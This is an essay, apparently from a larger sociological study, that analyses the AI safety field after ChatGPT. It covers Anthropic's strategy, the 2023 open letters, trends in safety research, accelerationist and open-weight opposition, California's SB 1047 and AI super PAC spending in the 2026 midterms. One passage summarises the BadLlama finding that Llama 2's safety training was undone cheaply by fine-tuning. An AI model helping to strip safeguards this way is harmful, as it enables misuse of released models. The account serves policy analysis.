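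Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, lists reasons to doubt that Anthropic is different, including its heavy spending on computing power and its remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions. Anthropic had delayed its Mythos model, refused to sell to companies based in China and fought the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them on it. Amodei's list is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up sales for its principles, but weaker evidence that it would give up its position as a leading lab.

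Some dangers probably appear only in the most capable models, so somebody has to study those models. But researchers need only access to a model to study it, not ownership of the company that sells it. A government could, for instance, require labs to open their systems to outside scientists. The best reply is that no government has yet guaranteed such access, and companies can withdraw access they grant voluntarily.

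Owning the lab solves that problem, but the lab needs enormous sums to stay at the frontier, so it must find customers and investors and then train the next model before its rivals do. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is now to have AI improve AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its competitors if this fails. The signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement object to this plan in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), complaining that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control and yet races to build it first. The argument for taking part is therefore convincing only if the lab would give up its lead when keeping it becomes the greater danger, and none of the three has faced that choice and done so.

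### Do new ideas come from challengers?

Fligstein and McAdam predict in their Proposition 15 that skilled incumbents will defend the status quo, so any new frame must come from challengers or invaders. Goldstone and Useem call this "plainly false". They think incumbents start social change more often than challengers, because people at the top may be the first to see new opportunities or notice that the old rules are failing. Toyota's leaders changed labour rules and factory operations to compete with General Motors, and Mikhail Gorbachev began to reform the Soviet Union well before his challengers had any impact.

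DeepMind fits Proposition 15 well. Its founders were outsiders with a goal that established researchers dismissed, and their worries about superintelligence came from a small community on the edge of academia. OpenAI fits less well. Musk and Altman came from other industries, which makes them invaders, but they were rich and well connected, and they recruited Sutskever from Google. Anthropic is the best case for Goldstone and Useem. Its founders had senior positions at a leading lab, and they started a new one because they thought their old lab's approach was inadequate.

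Even so, none of these people reformed an incumbent from inside. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a different structure and failed. OpenAI's directors used their authority and lost their seats. Amodei left, and said on a podcast in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive when you could take people you trust and pursue your own. The proposition therefore survives in a narrower form, in which incumbent organisations resist a new frame even though some of their senior people invent or adopt it. But if everyone who leaves to pursue a new idea counts as a challenger from that moment, no example could refute the theory.

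The founders' behavior now that they are incumbents is a fairer test. Amodei, who leads one of the top companies, has departed from the status quo by calling for the industry to pace the development of its most powerful models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Goldstone and Useem could cite Amodei's proposal as another case of elites changing the rules to meet a threat. Fligstein and McAdam could reply that limiting everyone's pace would also tend to preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Their reply would be less convincing if Anthropic accepted a rule that disadvantaged it more than its rivals.

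## Was ChatGPT an outside shock to machine learning?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free trial. The chatbot ran on an improved version of GPT-3, a language model (a program that predicts the next word of a text) that OpenAI had offered to developers since 2020. According to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*, the main novelty was in how people used it. Earlier users had typed the beginning of a text for the program to continue, whereas ChatGPT's users asked a question and got an answer, although the underlying process was the same.

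### What changed within months

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic that ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its release. Cybernetic Forests mistakenly attributes this figure to OpenAI.

Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly of $10 billion, and two weeks later added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The *New York Times* had reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February, and a factual mistake in an advertisement for it contributed to a fall of about $100 billion in the company's market value in one day. Anthropic released Claude to customers in March, and in April Google announced that it was merging DeepMind with its other main laboratory, Google Brain.

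Researchers who worked on language felt the change first. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 of them. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems people were working on disappeared in a day. At a leading conference a week after ChatGPT's release, people asked one another whether it would be the last such conference. Nazneen Rajani, then at the AI company Hugging Face, said the company dismissed some of its researchers and told the rest to choose between building large models and adapting them to follow instructions.

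Journalists and politicians also took an interest. The linguist Emily Bender, a critic of language models, counted only five workdays without a media inquiry between January and June 2023. A podcast by Longview Investigations recounts Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate that May, when senators asked him which rules he wanted and John Kennedy of Louisiana asked whether he would be qualified to administer them.

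Several studies show the scale of the change. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, used a language model to find papers about language models at 77 computer science conferences. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected AI preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. Stanford HAI tracked investment and how often legislators around the world mentioned AI, and the Pew Research Center asked Americans how they felt about AI.

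| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers at 77 conferences | 2,027 in 2022 | 3,854 in 2023, 7,109 in 2024 |
| AI preprints | 14,805 in 2022 | 21,847 in 2023, 33,061 in 2024 |
| Private investment in generative AI | About $3 billion in 2022 | $25.2 billion in 2023 |
| Mentions of AI in legislatures | 1,247 in 2022 | 2,175 in 2023 |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% in December 2022 | 52% in summer 2023 |

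Some of the growth in language-model research would have happened without ChatGPT. Language-model papers had already increased by 27 percent in 2022, and preprints by 18 percent. But in 2023 papers increased by 90 percent and preprints by 48 percent, which is too sharp a change for the earlier trend to explain. By 2024, more than 60 percent of papers at the main language conferences were about language models, as were about 20 percent at general machine learning conferences.

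### Outside which field?

An exogenous shock comes from outside a field, but OpenAI was already part of machine learning. Its researchers published at the same conferences as others in the field, and their GPT-3 paper won an award at NeurIPS in 2020. Part of the method behind ChatGPT came from AI safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them safety specialists, showed how to train a system on human judgements. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, a second program learns to predict which they prefer, and the system learns to produce outputs that the second program rates highly. OpenAI later used this method to make its language models follow instructions.

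If the field includes everyone who does machine learning research, ChatGPT was a successful move by one of its members. In that case, it resembles the rarer crises that, according to Fligstein and McAdam, build up inside a field through small changes, as when baseball teams began to hire better players. OpenAI had made each model larger than the last, and some researchers expected the result. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania told Quanta Magazine that he had his "career-existential crisis" in 2020, when he found that GPT-3 could do in one attempt many of the tasks he had spent his career on.

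In internet search, OpenAI was an outsider attacking a settled incumbent, which Fligstein and McAdam would call an invasion. Google had built comparable chatbots but held them back, partly because a mistake could damage its reputation. OpenAI had much less reputation to lose, and it had help from Microsoft, an incumbent in other markets that had long wanted a larger share of search.

The shock to academic machine learning came from a proximate field, the product market. Fligstein and McAdam say that such shocks change either who depends on whom for resources or how producers deal with their audience. Both changed here. Academics who wanted to study the best models had to pay a company for access to a product whose workings it kept secret, and their colleagues derided the results as "API science", after the interface customers use to access the models. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, who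 also works for Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that researchers now choose titles to attract journalists and technology enthusiasts more than professors.

This description of the shock is the most useful one for the question of AI safety, because it explains how a product could change research agendas without new theory or a change in who sat on conference committees. The shock was also partly an invasion, since academics had regarded the company researchers who made models ever larger as outsiders, according to Sam Bowman, who has since moved from New York University to Anthropic. ChatGPT was not a general crisis like a war or a depression, because no government or economy broke down.

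ChatGPT's effect on the academic incumbents was mixed. Some doctoral students formed support groups, and others had to change their dissertation topics. But universities rose in the rankings for language-model papers. Google had been first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, and Xia and colleagues found that by 2024 universities such as Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University were among the leaders. Language research came close to what Fligstein and McAdam would call a crisis, but in machine learning as a whole, professors mostly changed their topics and went on competing on benchmarks.

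### Naming the threat

Fligstein and McAdam expect a shock to create an opening for challengers by hurting incumbents, but ChatGPT made the leading labs richer. It still helped AI safety advocates by giving the public direct experience of a capable system and a reason to ask whether its makers knew what they were doing. To turn that attention into a conflict, someone had to describe AI as a threat, and organisations had to take up the cause.

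Geoffrey Hinton was the most influential person to do so. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google after a decade to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and he also worried about false information and lost jobs. AI safety advocates had given such warnings for years, but Hinton had helped to invent the technology. Of his old allies, Yoshua Bengio also began to warn of catastrophe that spring, while Yann LeCun dismissed such fears. By then all three were incumbents, so Hinton and Bengio count as defectors, and in theory their defection should make transformation of the field more likely.

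Hinton's description of the threat did little to unite the challengers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes a 2023 interview in which he called the replacement of humans by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, said that year that the other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct. He may be logically right, but this was a poor way to recruit researchers who had spent their careers on those issues.

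Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* doubts that Hinton's warning achieved much, because the news moved on. It argues that mass movements often form in response to a disaster, as the anti-nuclear movement did after Chernobyl, and that AI had not had one. The security incidents involving AI agents in 2026 come closer to being one. But an episode of contention needs only organised groups that are willing to break a field's rules, and two were ready in 2023, even though few people protested in the streets. The Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014, and Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, helped to found the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Both already had staff, donors and contacts among researchers when ChatGPT was released, which largely explains how they could act within months.

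### The letters of March and May 2023

Machine learning researchers normally criticise one another through papers, reviews and talks. In late March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Bengio signed it, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI that same month. Anyone could sign online. Some early names were false, and the institute had to hold back new signatures until its staff could check them. The letter eventually drew more than 30,000 signatures.

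The signatories had different reasons for signing. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT approached the first hundred about their motives, and "relatively few" were worried about a looming threat to humanity, according to an MIT News summary. The first hundred were not a random sample, but the finding fits what some signatories said at the time. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told Analytics India Magazine that he had signed because only the largest technology companies governed an increasingly powerful technology that he thought should be under democratic control. The letter could attract both him and people who feared extinction because it contained one specific request, which they could support for different reasons.

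On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it at launch, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading labs: Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

None of those three had signed the March letter, which would have required them to stop what they were doing. The May statement, which they did sign, required nothing in particular. They may have had other reasons for not signing the letter, since some people who feared AI thought a six-month pause was unworkable or badly designed. Even so, the contrast is consistent with incumbents accepting a challenger's description of a problem more readily than a remedy that requires them to give something up. Signing the May statement also placed the executives among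 those warning the world about the executives' own products.

The May statement was therefore a weaker breach of the field's conventions than the March letter. The Future of Life Institute had already organised an open letter in 2015, but it asked for more research on making AI beneficial, which few researchers would oppose. Asking the state to halt other people's experiments was a departure, and opponents soon responded with their own manifestos and organisations. Such requests have since become familiar. In 2025 the institute published a statement against developing "superintelligent" AI until there is proof that people can control it. PR Daily's *Open letter on AI safeguards puts pressure on tech companies to respond* reported that the more than 32,000 signatories included Wozniak and Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist.

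### What the letters achieved

No leading lab announced a pause because of the March letter, but it gave supporters a reason to appear in the news. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who had signed, explained his decision on BBC radio, and he and two colleagues between them spoke to the *Irish Times* and several other outlets, according to *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a page by their research centre, CSER. Osborne thought the letter's critics had missed its effect on what politicians were willing to discuss, and that debates about the harms of AI had begun in many countries. A signatory has an obvious interest in believing this, and the release of GPT-4 two weeks before the letter would have produced some of the same debates.

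The effect on public opinion is harder to establish. In early April a YouGov poll found that 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause, but nobody had asked them the same question before the letter, and many had probably not thought about the subject until the pollsters raised it. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* describes a more direct test from the same month. It compared the answers of 300 Americans, in groups of 50, before and after they saw a news item, such as a CNN interview in which Russell argued for a pause. This design measures opinion only minutes after people see the item, so it can't show whether the letter had a longer effect, and groups of 50 can reveal only large effects.

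Politicians' own words are better evidence of the letters' influence. In April twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law published a reply to the March letter. They disagreed with its more alarmist claims but shared some of its concerns and asked for an international summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the May statement in her annual address. Governments went on to hold summits and set up safety institutes. Wang dates policymakers' growing focus on safety to the release of ChatGPT, and without ChatGPT the letters would probably have had far fewer readers. The letters are better seen as one way the shock reached politics than as a separate cause.

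### Was AI safety already rising?

A sceptic could reply that AI safety had been gaining ground for years and that ChatGPT only made it visible. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growth since 2016. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Toner and Acharya (2022) drew on more than 15,000 papers in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*.

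The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research, found in *The state of global AI safety research* that the number of safety articles grew 315 percent between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports 312 percent growth between 2018 and 2023, a period that includes the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Safety made up about 2 percent of AI research in both periods. These figures show no sudden jump, though many articles published in 2023 must have been under way before ChatGPT appeared.

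Surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences also do not show that ChatGPT changed many minds about safety. The research group AI Impacts found that 49 percent wanted society to give AI safety research more priority in 2016, 69 percent in the summer of 2022 and 70 percent in October 2023. The median estimate of the chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for instance by causing human extinction, was 5 percent each time. Only about one in six of those invited answered the last two surveys, so people with strong views may be overrepresented. Another survey in the summer of 2022 found that 36 percent of language researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

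Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 percent of the total) to 160 in 2023 (1.5 percent), 580 in 2024 (4.0 percent) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). Papers on AI ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent, and safety overtook them in 2025. The share of safety papers was already growing before ChatGPT could have had much influence, but the steepest rise came afterwards.

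The definitions explain much of the disagreement. ETO includes subjects such as algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning, which were well established before 2022. Silva counts only work on highly capable systems and their dangers, and so classifies a paper on fooling a language model as safety but one on fooling an ordinary image classifier as reliability. As researchers switched to language models, some would have moved into the safety category without changing their interests much. This can't be the whole explanation, because safety papers multiplied by 3.6 in 2024, while the language-model papers that Xia and colleagues counted did not quite double. The two studies cover different sets of conferences, though.

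The sceptic is right that researchers' sympathy for AI safety came before ChatGPT, but it took ChatGPT for large numbers of them to start working on it. We can't tell from funding figures how much of this was due to money. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX went bankrupt 19 days before the release, so donation figures spanning that period reflect both the loss of a major donor and a gain in public attention.

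The new work also addressed different concerns from those in the letters. In 2020 more than half of the safety papers in Silva's sample were about understanding how models work. By 2025 about 60 percent dealt with attacks, defences, controlling what models can do, and testing them for harmful behaviour, which are practical problems for any company with a public chatbot. Over the six years, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, detecting deception by AI, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Researchers publish much of their work on these subjects outside the conferences, so the figure understates the total. But the people who joined AI safety through the conferences after ChatGPT mostly worked on the problems that came with the product.

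## Who organised against AI safety after 2023?

Four groups have organised against AI safety advocates since the open letters of 2023: accelerationists, defenders of open-weight models, investors speaking for start-ups, and officials worried about China. Some people belong to more than one group, but the groups want different things, so a concession that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

Most of those who organised against AI safety suspect that its advocates are on the side of the powerful. In this view, frontier labs want regulation because it would keep competitors out, and people who fear AI give them a respectable reason to ask for it.

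### Accelerationists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as a small online movement whose name mocks effective altruism. Its best-known member called himself "Based Beff Jezos" until December 2023, when *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Verdon and his co-writers argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy, and that people should help intelligence spread because it does this so well. In their 2022 statement of principles, they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence. The argument is weak because a tendency in physics does not give anyone a reason to promote it.

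In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October 2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cost lives, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas includes existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety, so he was attacking AI ethics researchers as well as AI safety researchers.

Andreessen is right that delay has a downside. If AI will speed up the search for new medicines, people will die in every month of a pause who might have lived. But this is a decisive argument against a pause only if the chance of AI causing a disaster is negligible. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that AI will not want to kill anyone because it is not alive. That is a poor reason for confidence, since a computer worm is not alive either and can still do things its author never intended.

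The same essay describes the incumbents as he saw them, using the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Prohibition, in which Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers quietly profited from the ban. In his version, safety advocates are the Baptists, and the bootleggers are chief executives who hope for "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Verdon also thought centralised control of AI was a greater danger than AI itself.

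Verdon's movement had little besides online attention, though admirers such as Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to their social media names. Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, managed tens of billions of dollars.

### Defenders of open-weight models

Defenders of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, include academics, nonprofits and very large companies. In October 2023, just before the British government's AI safety summit, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on safety and openness. The signatories, who included Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, accepted that people can abuse open models but called the idea that only tight, proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

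In December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with about 50 other companies, universities and research bodies. The founders advertised more than $80 billion in combined annual research spending, but this came from the members' own budgets, and very little of it related to defending openness.

LeCun named the incumbents most directly. In the same week as the Mozilla statement, he accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, one of the largest companies in the world. Mark Zuckerberg was fairly frank about Meta's interest in a 2024 essay, writing that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Free models cost Meta little in lost sales and hurt rivals that charge for theirs. University researchers had a different interest in open models, which let them study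 a capable system without asking its owner's permission.

### The open-weight dispute on its merits

Open weights limit the power of the companies that own the best models. A company that keeps its weights private can raise prices, withdraw a model that researchers were studying or decide which opinions the model will express, and users have to accept this or leave. It has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer. Much academic safety research depends on open weights because they let outsiders examine a model's internal computations and check its maker's claims about it.

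The case against openness is that users can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall its weights. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new examples. If a company discovers criminals misusing a model it runs on its own servers, it can close their accounts or change the model, but a published model stays available permanently.

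Defenders of open models reply that the test should be marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with a search engine or a closed model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) and found that most existing studies of misuse had not applied it fully. The US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion that July, recommending that the government monitor open models but not restrict them yet. This was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it is less reassuring as a permanent policy because the marginal risk grows as models improve, and the first clear evidence that it has become too high may come after someone has published the weights.

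The protection closed models offer depends partly on how quickly open ones catch up. Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were roughly a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026 and measure general ability, not the ability to do harm. Companies can also shorten the lag by training open models on the answers of closed ones, though this may copy the answers better than the underlying skill.

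A short lag between closed and open models weakens both sides' arguments. Keeping a dangerous model closed gives defenders only a few months, though these could be valuable if, for example, software companies use them to fix the flaws the model has found. A ban on open models in one country would achieve little if companies elsewhere, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, kept publishing theirs. But if powerful open models will arrive so soon anyway, their supporters can hardly claim that the benefits depend on publishing each one immediately.

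The best compromise is to test the most dangerous version of a model before publishing it. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, found that it was still less capable than a closed model OpenAI already sold, and then published the gpt-oss weights. The test is only as reliable as the researchers' imitation of real attackers, and a company that wants to publish has some reason not to try too hard.

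### Investors speaking for start-ups

In July 2024 Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz announced that their firm would enter politics on behalf of start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". They wrote that "bad government policies are now the #1 threat to Little Tech". Y Combinator, which has invested in thousands of start-ups, made similar arguments. The economics are plausible, since a safety audit costs about the same for a rich company as for a poor one and so takes a larger share of the poor one's budget.

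Investors who speak for start-ups also have other interests. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, owns shares in OpenAI. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would affect its largest companies and spare nearly all its small ones.

Sociologists have some sympathy with the underlying theory. In *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026) draw on Fligstein's earlier work on markets to argue that dominant firms can press the state either for rules that impose prohibitive costs on new entrants or for the removal of rules. The fact that a law regulates therefore does not show whether it serves incumbents. Its terms and its supporters are better evidence.

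### Officials and the race with China

Some officials argue that strict safety rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones carried on. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He also suggested that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, officials should ask whom the rules would benefit. That October David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Unlike the other groups, these officials have the authority to make or block binding rules.

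The argument that safety rules would help China catch up depends on how much a given rule would slow a lab, which its proponents seldom specify. A requirement to publish a safety plan costs a lab a few salaries, while a six-month pause could lose it its lead. Proponents also tend to overlook that China has regulated chatbots since 2023, though mostly to control their output.

The officials and the open-weight coalition are awkward allies, because Chinese developers can download American open models like anyone else. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one of Meta's open models. Once Chinese companies had strong open models of their own, American defenders of openness could argue that the rest of the world would build on Chinese technology if American companies stopped releasing theirs.

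### California's SB 1047

The groups first fought together over SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its sponsors. Unlike the center's 2023 statement, the bill would have put legal duties on the labs.

According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from biological weapons or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to:

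- write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- be able to shut down every copy of the model they controlled
- test the model before release, and keep it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

Wiener told critics that these thresholds exempted most start-ups, as Ghaffary (2024) reported. He was right, at least about the direct effects.

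The more serious objection was that nobody would publish an open-weight model if they had to be able to switch off every copy. But according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, the shutdown requirement applied only to models that developers themselves controlled, so downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". In *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, the bill's supporters added that developers could publish any model they had tested and reasonably judged free of highly hazardous capabilities.

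Both replies were accurate, but they left out the bill's more difficult requirement that developers take reasonable care over "derivatives", including copies that other people had fine-tuned. A company that spent $150 million on a model would have needed to consider, before publishing it, that a stranger could remove its safeguards for $50,000. The stranger would have become the responsible developer only if he spent more than $10 million and used a very large amount of computing. The requirement might have made it legally impossible to publish a model that could help to build a weapon. Supporters would say that this was the purpose of the bill, since removing the safeguards is what makes such a model dangerous.

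Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on it. Anthropic supported the bill only after its sponsor, Scott Wiener, had accepted several of the company's amendments, including one that stopped the state from suing over careless safety practices before they had caused any harm or imminent threat. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, called it "ill-informed".

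This line-up does not fit regulatory capture, in which incumbents use regulation to keep out competitors, because three of the largest incumbents opposed the bill. Anthropic's support fits a little better, but the bill would have applied to Anthropic too.

The bill passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) mentioned that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill regulated models by size, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He thought it could give the public a "false sense of security" (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Taken literally, he was objecting that the bill covered too little, which few of its opponents believed. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, was milder and did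 not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The next large contest was over who would sit in Congress. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) points out that one of the group's leaders had been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake had shown in 2024 how to punish a few opponents and reward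 friends in both parties.

Public First started some months later to counter it and favours stricter safeguards. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a group's other work frees money for campaigns.

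The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a safe House seat in New York. Alex Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future wanted to make an example of him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The table lists the main contests for which the sums are known.

| Contest | Leading the Future and allies | Public First | Result |
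|---|---|---|---|
| New York, House primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None reported | Graham lost |
| San Francisco, House | None reported | $3 million for Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
| North Carolina, House primary | None reported | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Florida 25th district, House | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
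| Montana 1st district, House | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None reported | Flint lost |

Sataua cites a tracker's total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. The difference probably comes from state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the next governor of Florida, and from spending that names no congressional candidate.

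Both sides claimed success. Of the candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 of 48 won seats in Congress, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. But Leading the Future's win rate shows very little about the effect of money, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

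Leading the Future also lost funding as a result of defeating Bores. Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, by October even Altman thought AI money in politics was clearly not working.

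Some winning candidates disagreed with their backers. Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future had paid for his advertisements. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails. Leading the Future may still get some of what it paid for, since blocking a law is easier than passing one and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. But the 60-vote requirement also makes it harder to pass the national rulebook the group wants.

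Scott Wiener won the House seat that Nancy Pelosi was leaving, defeating a candidate she had endorsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Pelosi had criticised his AI safety bill, SB 1047. Opponents criticised Wiener for the money from Public First. He replied that the group supported him because he was the first legislator in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Wiener wrote SB 1047 before Public First existed, so its money can't explain his views, though it may have helped him win.

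### Bystanders and counter-movements

Goldstone and Useem object that fields contain more than incumbents and challengers. They describe neutral bystanders whom either side can recruit, and counter-movements that favour neither side but oppose a certain group or social change. They also think that many fights over institutions are between elites, and that states have their own agendas.

The elections support them most clearly on bystanders. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most of these voters take no part in machine learning research, and HR NEWS attributes their anger more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI. Yet both networks had to take them into account. Annie Andrews called Graham, whom she beat in South Carolina, "Data Center Darline". *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that this anger helped Democrats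 win, and in an exit poll two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good.

It is hard to say how many votes this changed. Democrats gained almost everywhere, including in places where AI was hardly an issue, and HR NEWS notes that voters did not consider AI a high priority. Stan points out that most Republicans with money from either network lost in the closest races, which Sataua tallied.

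The evidence fits the claim about counter-movements less well. Effective accelerationism is the best example, since Verdon's followers opposed a group of people and an idea without defending any particular company. Few of the other groups stood outside the contest between incumbents and challengers. Defenders of open-weight models are mostly challengers to the closed labs, and their richest ally is Meta, an incumbent in other markets. The super PAC Leading the Future looks like an ordinary defence by incumbents, funded by OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Opponents of AI safety can also start outside the industry's disputes and later join them, as Andreessen did when he went from denouncing a cartel of AI companies to funding the super PAC alongside OpenAI's president.

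Goldstone and Useem's other two points are stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI's president are both incumbents, and they funded opposite sides of the same election. Fligstein and McAdam could treat Anthropic as an incumbent that has defected, but "defected" is not quite right, because Anthropic has kept its market position and gained political influence. Newsom's veto message also reads more like an official protecting an important industry in his state than a referee between two sides.

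Vertesi and colleagues call the public arguments over AI safety and regulation "decoys", which draw critics into debates about the technology while its builders accumulate money, land and computing power. Election funding gives this view some support, since AI companies' founders, executives and investors financed both of the main networks. But Vertesi and colleagues count a decoy as useful to the industry even when sincere critics create it, which makes it hard to see what evidence could show that a debate had harmed the industry. The data-centre votes might be such evidence, because they obstruct construction itself.

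Those voters are not dependable allies for AI safety advocates, though. Someone who opposes a data centre because of her electricity bill may change her mind if the company offers to pay it, and she has no particular reason to care what models the company trains there.

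## Which rules came out of the conflict, and have they held?

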